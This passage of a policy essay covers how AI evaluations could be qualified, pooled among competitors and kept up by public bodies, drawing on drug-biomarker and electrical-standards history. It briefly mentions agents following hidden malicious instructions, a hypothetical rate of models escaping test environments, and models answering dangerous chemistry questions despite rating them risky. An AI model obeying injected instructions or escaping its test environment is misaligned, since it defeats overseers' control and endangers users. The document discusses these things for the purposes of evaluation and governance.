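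To avoid the problem that AIM-NASH has in Europe, the original decision should state which changes need no new application. For example, the owner might be allowed to replace up to five tasks as long as the frozen models' scores stay within an agreed margin.

### What qualification would save

A developer could cite the qualification instead of defending the test again for each new model. It would still have to run the test, show that it followed the protocol, and carry out the novice study if the score was too high. The regulator would still have to check the logs and consider other routes to harm. A developer that chose a different test would have to justify it from the beginning, which would make it harder to pick whichever test gives the most favorable score.

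Whether qualifying a test is worth the effort depends on how often developers use it before it expires. Suppose that judging the test within a single safety report takes six weeks of staff time, and that qualifying it takes 60. Qualification then saves time once the test appears in more than ten reports. If ten developers each submit four models a year, the regulator saves 180 weeks of work in the first year. If only two developers do, judging the test in each report would take 48 weeks that year, less than qualifying it. Qualification would save nothing if the review took as long as AIM-NASH's, because the models in the evidence package would be obsolete before the decision.

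A regulator could therefore start with individual acceptance and publish its reasons and the evidence it relied on each time. Once several developers had used the same test, much of the material for a qualification package would already be public, including results from models that were never released.

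## Pooling evaluation research among competitors

Once a regulator accepts an evaluation method, every developer can use it, whoever paid for the research. Suppose that validating the hypothetical cyber benchmark costs $10 million, mostly for uplift studies, and would save each of eight developers $2 million in repeated work. Together they would save $16 million, but no single developer would pay $10 million to save $2 million. If all eight split the cost, each would pay $1.25 million and still save money overall. A developer that let the others pay would do even better, because it would save $2 million without contributing.

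| Developers paying | Cost to each ($ million) | Cost to each with a $4 million public grant |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 2.00 |

Without the grant, the deal fails once four developers leave, because the other four would each pay more than they save. The grant would let a group of just three break even.

In a precompetitive consortium, competitors jointly fund research that they all need but none of them sells. Members usually get benefits that outsiders don't, such as early data and a say in which methods to test. *The Critical Path Institute's Approach to Precompetitive Sharing and Advancing Regulatory Science* (Woosley, Myers and Goodsaid, 2010) cites computer chips, cable television and high-definition television as industries where this has worked.

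Even a company willing to pay for everything would have trouble doing the work alone. According to Drug Discovery Online's *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006), drug companies' own safety tests were of limited value to the FDA because no independent party had validated them. The Institute of Medicine's *Accelerating the Development of Biomarkers for Drug Safety* (2009) found that companies had few incentives and many disincentives to try unproven tests in their trials. An odd reading on a new test could raise doubts about a drug, and nobody knew how to resolve them. Universities did not fill the gap either, and *Public-private partnerships as driving forces in the quest for innovative medicines* lists their lack of interest in regulatory science and standard methods among the causes of slow drug development.

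### The Critical Path Institute

The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a non-profit in Tucson, Arizona, opened in 2005, a year after the FDA's Critical Path report. Its founding partners were the FDA, the University of Arizona and the research organisation SRI International. Drug Discovery Online reported that by March 2006 C-Path had received more than $11 million from the state, local governments, foundations and other donors.

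That month C-Path announced the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, whose members were SRI and eight drug companies, including Merck, Novartis and Pfizer. Each company would disclose the details of laboratory tests it had developed to detect damage caused by drugs, and another member would try to reproduce the results. C-Path would then summarise the findings and submit them to the FDA, which advised the consortium but was not a member. An FDA grant and membership fees pay for the work, and members also contribute their own research.

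US antitrust law forbids competitors from fixing prices or dividing up markets, but it is more lenient about joint research. Courts must weigh a research venture's benefits against any harm to competition, and a venture that notifies the government is liable only for actual damages rather than the usual triple damages. Even so, Wechsler (2006) says in *Washington Report* that it took dozens of lawyers to define an area in which the drug companies could safely work together. *Why Medical Product Development Has Special Requirements* (Woosley, 2010), by C-Path's president, lists data definitions, performance standards, test methods, and knowledge of diseases as things companies can share, but does not list drug candidates.

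Members could see the data on test methods and license any patentable technology that resulted. Wechsler warned that such projects could still collapse if some members did too little work or fought over patents.

### Seven kidney markers

The consortium's first success concerned kidney damage. Doctors usually look for it by measuring creatinine and urea nitrogen in the blood, but healthy kidneys have so much spare capacity that these can stay normal while tissue is dying. The consortium considered 22 possible replacements and judged that seven, all measured in urine, had enough supporting data. C-Path submitted them on 15 June 2007. On 7 April 2008, the American and European regulators announced a joint decision to qualify them, and Japan followed in 2010.

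*Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009) sets out the evidence for the FDA. Scientists at three sites gave rats compounds known to damage kidneys, measured the biomarkers and examined the kidneys under a microscope.

| | Merck | Novartis | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds that damage kidneys | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Compounds that do not | 9 | 2 | 0 |
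| New markers measured | KIM-1, albumin, trefoil factor-3 | KIM-1, clusterin, total protein, cystatin C, β2-microglobulin | KIM-1 |

Only KIM-1, a protein that injured kidney cells produce, had data from more than one site. The other six markers each relied on one company's measurements, which was much less cross-testing than the consortium had promised.

The reviewers compared markers by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a marker ranks a randomly chosen injured rat as more damaged than a randomly chosen healthy one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. KIM-1 beat both blood tests at Merck, and at Novartis it beat them for damage to the kidney's tubules. Trefoil factor-3 did not beat either blood test, but it qualified because it added information to them.

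The reviewers, Blank and colleagues, were concerned that the companies had tested few compounds, and they wanted more assurance that the pathologists did not know which animals had received which treatment. They therefore accepted the markers only for voluntary use in rats, alongside the standard tests, and did not qualify them for deciding when to stop dosing people.

All three sites tested two compounds, the antibiotic gentamicin and the cancer drug cisplatin. Both were already known to harm kidneys, so companies could compare tests without revealing anything about their own new drugs.

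### From rats to people

Approval for use in people took much longer. In October 2011 the consortium joined a four-year, $4 million project with the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, and the two submitted their data to the FDA in July 2015. In October 2018 the agency qualified a score that combines six urine markers. Three of them (KIM-1, clusterin and cystatin C) were among the original seven from the rat studies.

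BioCentury's *FDA grants first qualification of a clinical safety biomarker* (2018) reported that the combined score was the first safety marker the FDA had qualified for human trials. Companies may use it in early trials on healthy volunteers, but only to compare groups, not to monitor individuals.

According to C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, members have shared more than 90 laboratory and animal studies and more than ten clinical ones. Their work also led the FDA to qualify a liver enzyme in 2025. FDA review is still slow. The consortium filed a plan for another kidney panel in September 2022, and the agency accepted it in December 2024.

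No test could detect drug damage to blood vessels in people. The consortium found candidate markers in animals, but Sauer, Walker and Porter (2015) report in *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* that the relevant proteins behave differently in humans, so the markers did not carry over directly. There was also no accepted human test to compare them with. Regulators issued letters encouraging further study but did not qualify the markers. AI evaluators could have the same two problems if they validated a test for deception on small models with planted faults and then used it on much stronger ones.

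Sauer and colleagues, who worked at C-Path, also admit that sharing remained incomplete. Companies that used the new markers often withheld the results to protect a competitive advantage or because they feared liability. C-Path was considering a central database run by a neutral third party. Consortia also rarely worked together, partly because each feared that its rivals would make it less relevant.

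### The AI bodies

NIST set up a consortium on AI safety in February 2024 with more than 200 members. The founding members included Amazon, Anthropic and Apple as well as universities, banks and a trade union institute (NIST, 2024). By December the consortium had over 290 members. That month, members presented a template for reporting risks, findings on how to evaluate chemical and biological misuse, and an assessment of safeguards (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*).

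In May 2026 NIST relaunched its consortium as the NIST AI Consortium, with six task groups. They cover draft testing standards, annotation for risk assessments, gaps in evaluation methods, the limitations of generative AI, documentation templates, and chemical and biological security. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said that work would resume in earnest in August. Members may contribute expertise, products, data or models, so a company can take part without revealing any test results. The group's size also makes disclosure less likely, since few companies would show an embarrassing result to hundreds of organisations.

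The Frontier Model Forum is much smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes reports on safety practices and has supported outside research through a fund of more than $10 million from companies and philanthropists. In 2025 its members agreed to share information with one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, but outsiders cannot easily judge how much they share.

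MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, is best known for MLPerf, which measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Companies that enter MLPerf inspect each other's submissions before publication, and they have the expertise and motive to find their rivals' mistakes. In 2024 MLCommons also released AILuminate, which tests chatbots' responses to prompts in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons keeps some of these prompts hidden.

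CAISI, NIST's centre for evaluating AI models, works mainly through separate agreements. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed research and data agreements with METR, RAND, Scale AI and others, which give CAISI access to private benchmarks. Under agreements with three leading developers, CAISI also gets access to models before release and shares results in confidence. A developer can therefore share unpublished results with the government without showing them to competitors, but those competitors learn nothing from its mistakes.

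NIST has also announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data without seeing it. Such software could let an evaluator test a model without seeing the model itself or revealing the questions to its owner. The agreement does not appear to have produced a published test yet.

CAISSI's agreement with Scale, which builds AI tests for companies and governments, has produced a benchmark. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Experts chose the questions, and the developers of the tested models have not seen them. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best model scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered even questions they had identified as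 potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when they rated the risk high and the benefit low.

Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much a model could help a novice. DualChem is a benchmark rather than an uplift study, so its accuracy scores are only indirect evidence of how much a model could help.

| Body | Who pays | Unpublished results |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium | NIST, with contributions in kind from members | Members need not share any |
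| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Members share some in confidence |
| MLCommons | Mainly member companies | MLPerf entrants review each other's before publication |
| CAISI and Scale | Each covers its own costs | CAISI and Scale work together on private questions |
| CAISI and OpenMined | Each covers its own costs | None announced |

The two CAISI agreements are of a type under which a federal laboratory can contribute staff and facilities but cannot pay its partner.

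### What AI companies could pool

Test harnesses are the easiest thing to share, because their code reveals little about a model, and several are already public. Companies would probably withhold the prompts and tools that get the best performance from their own models. They could still run a common harness first and report that result alongside any privately tuned one.

A "failed evaluation" can mean that the test was broken, for example because a file was missing, or that a sound test showed an unreleased model was dangerous. A company loses almost nothing by telling others about a broken test, and it saves them from repeating the mistake. Sharing evidence that its model is dangerous could help competitors, journalists or people suing the company. A consortium could therefore start with a shared list of broken tasks and unreliable graders.

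Companies could use old models with known faults as reference models, just as gentamicin and cisplatin served as reference drugs. They could give a retired model to a neutral host that runs tests on it without releasing the weights. They would not hand over the weights of their current products, which competitors could copy.

Pooling incident data would help most with rare events. Suppose a model escapes its test environment once in 50,000 runs. A company that makes 20,000 runs a year has a 33% chance of seeing at least one escape that year. Five such companies that share their records have an 86% chance, if the rate is the same for all of them. When Anthropic discovered that its partner's test environment was connected to the internet, any other developer with a similar setup would have wanted to know. A useful report could describe the faulty setting and how to detect it without including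 customer data, the company's name or details of unfixed weaknesses.

Companies could agree on how to measure a model's hacking skill with fairly little antitrust risk. An agreement not to release any model that scores above 20% on the test would be riskier, because it restricts what they sell. A consortium could lower the risk by publishing the test and leaving the threshold to a regulator or to each company.

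### Who controls the tests

Critics worry that companies will use such a consortium to influence the regulator. *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development* asks whether the FDA should partner with particular drug companies, and predicts accusations of bias. The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium gives some grounds for this worry. The FDA was a founding partner of C-Path, helped fund the consortium, advised it, supplied some of the rat data and then judged the result. Federico Goodsaid, who sat on the FDA's review team, later joined C-Path's president in writing the 2010 article on C-Path's approach. None of this proves bias, but the reviewers accepted all seven markers despite their concerns about the evidence.

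C-Path had several safeguards. It took money from governments and foundations as well as industry, and it submitted the data itself instead of leaving this to a drug company. Regulators could also compare every marker with damage visible under a microscope, which no company could redefine to suit its products. The most useful safeguard was that the FDA published its review, so anyone can see that six of the seven markers depended on a single company's data.

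In AI, the most likely form of capture is a consortium of developers choosing tests that their models already pass. Uplift studies could serve as a check, like the microscope, because their results would eventually contradict a benchmark that misses real help to novices. Developers could also influence tests through ownership. Meta, which develops AI models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025, so a company partly owned by a developer now helps write the government's tests. The government chose chemistry as DualChem's subject, which limits Scale's influence over what gets tested but not over which questions are included.

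NIST has a different conflict of interest. Its consortium now also aims to promote American AI technology, and FedScoop describes the change as part of a trend away from safety. NIST guards against one kind of misuse by requiring members to describe their participation only in approved wording, which states that NIST does not endorse their products. But members must also submit any outside article about the consortium to NIST for clearance before publishing it, so a member who thinks a test is too easy may find it hard to say so in public.

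## Establishing public bodies to maintain the standards

Even if the consortium that developed a test disbands, someone has to keep the reference models, replace leaked questions and correct faulty answer keys for as long as people use the test. Governments gave the equivalent work for weights and measures to permanent public bodies. Several governments have founded AI institutes since 2023, but most of these lack at least one thing a standards body needs.

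### What a standards body needs

A legal mandate protects a standards body's work when the government changes. Congress founded the National Bureau of Standards in 1901, and it took another act of Congress to rename it NIST in 1988. Stable funding matters because people use a reference to compare results from different years. If a test stops for two years, it may be impossible to fill the gap later, since developers may have withdrawn the models from that period.

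The body also has to hire scientists who could earn much more at the companies they would be testing. These scientists need access to models before release, with the safeguards off, and for long enough to repeat their tests. The body has to be independent enough to publish results that embarrass a developer or its own government.

These needs can conflict. Developers may give a body more access if it promises confidentiality, but the public then learns less from the tests. A government that gives a body the power to block products also has more reason to control the body's findings.

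### What NIST has sustained for decades

NIST has tested speech recognition, text retrieval and face recognition software for much longer than any AI institute has existed. It began its speech tests in 1987, for a research programme of the US defence department. The score was the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words actually spoken. Software that makes one error of each kind in a ten-word sentence has an error rate of 30%. Over the following two decades, NIST kept this scoring rule as it moved from read sentences with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words to newspaper text, news broadcasts and telephone conversations.

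In 1992 NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which still runs. Research teams search the same collection of documents for the same topics. NIST pools the documents each team ranked highest, and human assessors judge which are relevant. In the late 1990s Ellen Voorhees of NIST had several assessors judge the same documents. The sets of documents that any two assessors called relevant overlapped by less than half, but the ranking of the search systems hardly changed when she used a different assessor's judgments. Disagreement between graders may therefore matter little when evaluators only want to rank AI models, but it matters more when a decision depends on whether a score is above or below a threshold such as 20%.

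In 2010, a study that NIST commissioned from the research organisation RTI estimated that each dollar spent on TREC had brought American researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. NIST had an interest in a favourable result, but the teams' continued participation also suggests that they found the tests useful.

Face recognition is the closest precedent for testing commercial products. NIST has run vendor tests since 2000. Developers send it compiled software, which NIST runs on its own computers with photographs the developers have never seen. In 2018 the most accurate software failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014. A year later NIST tested 189 algorithms, named their developers, and reported that many of the algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces.

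All three programmes relied on other agencies as well as NIST's own budget. The defence department wanted better speech and search technology, and police, border and intelligence agencies wanted to know which face recognition software to buy. Participation was voluntary, but a vendor that skipped the face tests risked losing government customers.

A face recognition algorithm fits on an ordinary server, and its developer can give an institute a copy with little risk. But the weights of a leading AI model are among its developer's most valuable secrets, so an institute usually has to test the model on the developer's own servers.

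### One US centre with three names

The US government announced its AI Safety Institute at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The online profile *US AI Safety Institute* puts the institute's first budget, in March 2024, at $10 million. The institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August. Before the end of the year, it and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

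In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He asked it to help industry develop voluntary standards and to evaluate threats to national security. The new name dropped the word "safety", but the center still tested for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

The White House's AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. It recommends more than 90 actions, and NIST counts over 25 that name the agency directly. The plan calls for NIST to support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models, and to build and update national security tests. It also calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its framework for managing AI risks, and to check Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. Politicians can therefore choose which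 harms NIST's guidance covers, even if its scientists measure the remaining ones well.

Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, gave CAISI its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order also explains the wording of a NASA page, Friesen (2024), *What is Super Intelligence?*, which NASA updated in November 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out two rather different jobs for the institute. CAISSI is to evaluate "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It is also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help ensure US dominance of international standards. The second job will make it harder for CAISSI to persuade other countries that its tests are neutral.

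CAISI has good access to models for a body without legal powers. According to NIST, developers that sign agreements with the centre waive their terms of service so that its staff can try to defeat their models' safeguards. By June 2026 it had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The centre also chairs a task force on national security testing, whose members include the energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency (NSA), so it can borrow experts it could not hire. It probably needs to borrow them, since in March NIST asked its outside advisory committee how to speed up the recruitment of AI researchers.

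CAISI's published evaluations are less balanced than its access to models. NIST lists reports on several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A September 2025 report found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Anyone can download the Chinese models' weights and check such claims. CAISI shares its results on unreleased American models mainly with their developers, in confidence. Each report may be accurate, but someone who reads only the published ones will learn much more about the faults of Chinese models than of American ones. NIST avoided this problem in its face recognition tests by publishing every developer's results in the same form.

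### Britain, the European Union and Singapore

| | US: CAISSI | UK: AI Security Institute | EU: AI Office | Singapore: AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Decisions of the president and commerce secretary | Part of the science ministry, set up without legislation | The EU's AI Act | A university centre that the government designated in 2024 |
| Money | $10 million at first | About £66 million a year | The European Commission's budget | S$50 million for the host centre in 2022 |
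| Scientists | NIST staff, with experts from other agencies | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 staff, many of them lawyers and policy officials | University researchers |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power to demand access to models on the EU market | No legal power |
| Main doubt about independence | Also promotes American AI | Its ministry also promotes the AI industry | Part of the Commission, which has political aims | Depends on government grants |

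Britain's institute has the most money and the largest technical team. Its annual budget is about eight times the American institute's first budget at recent exchange rates, although NIST also spends money on AI outside that institute. The British institute also replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025, but its work continued without a comparable break. Its weakness is that the law does not require developers to send it models, so a developer that dislikes a report could stop.

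The AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers that no other body in the table can match. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are insufficient, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU. It can demand access through the developer's interface or to the source code, and since August 2026 it can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But access is of limited use without people who know which tests to run, and the office has sought outside contractors for some of its technical work.

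Singapore's institute is smaller, but it ran most of the multilingual work in the joint exercises. These tests used models that were already available, so they did not require the access Britain and the United States have negotiated. A small country can contribute by doing work the larger institutes neglect.

The International Network connects these bodies. Its other members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. A year later the Network replaced "safety institutes" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", which fairly describes what its members can agree on. They have published guidance on running tests, but the Network cannot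 set a pass mark or make a member adopt one. NIST also describes American participation as a way to reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", an aim that fits poorly with the hope that others will accept the Network's measurements.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, agrees with Daniel Carpenter that the FDA's veto improves the evidence about drugs. Its 2024 report *Lessons from the FDA for AI* argues that a regulator that controls who may enter the market can obtain information that companies would otherwise have little reason to produce.

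The history of American drug law supports having public bodies that maintain standards. From 1938 to 1962, a company had to show the FDA only that a new drug was safe. Congress then required controlled studies showing that drugs worked, and the agency had outside experts review the drugs already on sale. By 1984 it had taken final action on 3,443 products and found that 1,051 of them, about three in ten, were not effective, though companies had sold them for years.

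Supporters of voluntary standards can argue that NIST's speech, search and face recognition tests attracted participants without any law requiring them to enter, that a legal requirement would lock in today's immature methods, and that companies share more with a partner than with an enforcer. The first argument is weaker than it looks because vendors of face recognition software entered the tests to win customers, whereas the developer of a model that might help someone build a weapon gains very little from having that finding published.

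Government purchasing offers a middle course. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, to support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI models. If agencies refused to buy untested models, developers would have a reason to submit them for testing, as face recognition vendors did. But an agency mostly wants to know whether a model is useful and secure for its own staff, so a developer could meet all its requirements and still sell the public a model that helps criminals.

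A measurement institute can also keep its work voluntary while another body makes the tests compulsory, as state inspectors do for shop scales, so the choice is less stark than the two sides suggest. If AI testing were divided in a similar way, CAISSI could discuss the faults of its methods openly with developers, and the regulator would decide which results to demand.

In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies". Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also called for mandatory independent audits and cited that summer's incidents as evidence that voluntary openness was insufficient. At least one AI company, OpenAI, has also endorsed a requirement for outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI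 backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A new Super Intelligence Force is to implement it. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. A government regulator with legal powers supervises FINRA, the equivalent body for American stockbrokers. Without a similar supervisor, AI companies would both write the standards and decide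 what happens to companies that fail to meet them.

### The executive order of June 2026

By then the government was already influencing releases by other means. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up the following procedure:

1. The NSA tests models' advanced hacking abilities with classified benchmarks, as described in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).
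2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

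An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. Thirty days is enough time to run a benchmark many times, but probably not enough to recruit novices and complete an uplift study. Unless the government began the study earlier, it would have to rely on a substitute measure of how much a model helps attackers.

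CAISI had reported access for testing before release in March, which Ropes & Gray overlook when they call the order the administration's first direct engagement with such testing. But the order did move the decisive test from a civilian measurement institute, whose mandate covers unclassified evaluations, to an intelligence agency. There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret, but secrecy also prevents outside laboratories from checking the threshold, the grading or any stated uncertainty.

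On paper, the whole procedure is voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause in the order ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) welcomed the structure but criticised the order for not making it compulsory. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objected instead that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

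Heath's concern soon proved more relevant. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, so a developer negotiating a voluntary agreement with CAISI now deals with the department that can take its products off the market.

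In October, Conner noted that the government had still not published the framework. It remained unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could still share them with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would damage Britain's institute, which depends on early access to American models. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued in September for information about the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

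This arrangement compels developers without giving them the benefits that Carpenter attributes to the FDA. Drug companies run controlled trials because they know that the agency will ask for them. An AI developer that does not know what the government measures, or which result would block a release, cannot plan a study to provide the evidence required, so it has more reason to cultivate good relations with officials. Since neither the tests nor the results are public, other scientists cannot improve the methods.

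### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would put the government's power over releases into law. None had passed by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
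|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use |

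The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, had more Republican support. It would have required independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It was also meant to replace a patchwork of state rules, whereas none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

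FRONTIER and MONITOR depend on the quality of private evaluators, who would need something like the proficiency tests that clinical laboratories take. Otherwise a licence could depend on which evaluator a developer hired. SAFE AI avoids that problem by using government staff, but it would need many more of them than CAISSI appears to have. It would also make the centre a regulator, whereas NIST leaves the inspection of scales to others.

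SAFE AI would require the most demanding measurements. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISSI could require companies to set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities". Such a limit needs a scale on which growth means the same thing from one year to the next. The same progress produces a larger increase in task length on METR's revised test than on the original, so a company could keep to a tenfold limit on the old version and break it on the new one. The draft also allows limits on inputs such as computing power, which is much easier to measure but less informative about what a model can do.

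Most of SAFE AI's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The Super Intelligence Force is moving faster and has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Neither timetable leaves much time to validate the tests that evaluators will use. PathAI's software for reading liver biopsies took more than five years to qualify, even though experts' readings of the same biopsies were available for comparison.

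## How long electrical and radiation measurement took to mature

Other fields needed decades to build reliable systems of measurement, although people used those systems long before they were complete. Electrical resistance and X-ray dose are two of the best documented cases. Five stages make it possible to compare them:

1. **Need.** Failures or injuries show that people have to measure something.
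2. **Definition.** An international body agrees on what the unit means.
3. **Standard.** Laboratories can reproduce the unit and get nearly the same value.
4. **Calibration.** Ordinary users can send in their instruments for checking.
5. **Law.** A government writes the unit, or limits that depend on it, into law.

The stages don't always come in this order, and the date of the first is partly a matter of judgement.

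### The telegraph and the first ohm

Telegraph companies were the first to need electrical measurements on a large scale. When a seabed cable failed, an engineer on shore could work out where to send the repair ship by measuring the resistance of the wire up to the fault and dividing it by the resistance per mile. IEEE Milestones Wiki's *Standardisation of the Ohm* reports that a string of cable failures in 1853 and 1854 led to more care in testing wire and locating faults. But engineers had no common unit of resistance. The British calibrated their coils in miles of copper wire, the French in kilometres of iron wire and the Germans in miles of iron wire. *The Daniell Cell, Ohm's Law and the Emergence of the International System* (Jayson, 2015) adds that each company had its own standard.

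Physicists offered two solutions. In 1851 Wilhelm Weber published an "absolute" system that derived electrical units from mechanical ones. It needed no special reference object, but the measurements were delicate. In 1860 Werner von Siemens proposed defining the unit of resistance as the resistance of a column of pure mercury one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section. A laboratory could make its own column, but the unit had no simple relation to units of energy.

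In 1861 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee on electrical standards at the suggestion of the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. Hunt (2020), in *Units and Standards*, attributes this to conflicts over competing standards and rising demand from the telegraph industry. The committee defined its unit of resistance using the absolute system, which was based on the metre, gram and second, and used wire coils as the physical standard. The absolute unit was far too small for engineers, so the committee multiplied it by ten million. The resulting unit, later named the ohm, was about a tenth of the resistance of a mile of ordinary telegraph wire.

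To measure a coil in absolute units, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin spun it while the physicist James Clerk Maxwell read the angle of a small magnet hanging inside it. A coil that spins in the Earth's magnetic field generates a current. The current creates a second magnetic field, which turns the magnet away from north. Leaving out several corrections, the resistance is

R = π²N²aω / tan φ

where N is the number of turns in the coil, a is its radius, ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second and φ is the angle of the magnet. The strength of the Earth's field cancels out, because it drives the current but also pulls the magnet back towards north. What remains is a length divided by a time, so resistance in this system is a speed, and the committee's unit was ten million metres per second. An error of 1% in the radius produces an error of 1% in the resistance.

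The committee issued its official coils in February 1865, and Jenkin offered copies for £2 10s each. Matching one coil to another was easier than establishing how close the original was to its intended value of ten million metres per second. Lord Rayleigh, who later repeated the measurement in Cambridge, reported in *On the Determination of the Ohm* (reprinted 2011) that one physicist had found the unit nearly 2% too large, another had found it nearly 1% too small, and a third had almost confirmed the committee's value. Later work showed that the unit was about 1.3% too small.

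### Congresses, laws and national laboratories

Electric light and power made the problem more urgent in the 1880s. Power stations and factories had to measure current and voltage as well as resistance, and at first no country had a national laboratory to check their instruments, according to *Establishment and Maintenance of the Electrical Units* (Silsbee, 1949). An international congress in Paris gave the absolute units official status in 1881. A commission that followed it defined a "legal ohm" as the resistance of a mercury column 106 centimetres long, but no government adopted it in law. By the Chicago congress of 1893, the accepted length was 106.3 centimetres. Compared with the value laboratories agreed on in 1946, the legal ohm was about 0.2% too small and the Chicago ohm 0.05% too large.

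The Chicago congress also adopted recipes for the other two main units. An ampere was the current that deposited 0.001118 grams of silver per second from a solution, and the volt was based on the voltage of a chemical cell. Isolated laboratories could follow these recipes. But one ampere flowing through one ohm should produce exactly one volt, so any two of the units determine the third. Because the congress fixed all three separately, this relation no longer held by definition, and careful measurements would show a small discrepancy. On 12 July 1894 the US Congress nevertheless wrote both the absolute units and the recipes into law, treating them as equivalent.

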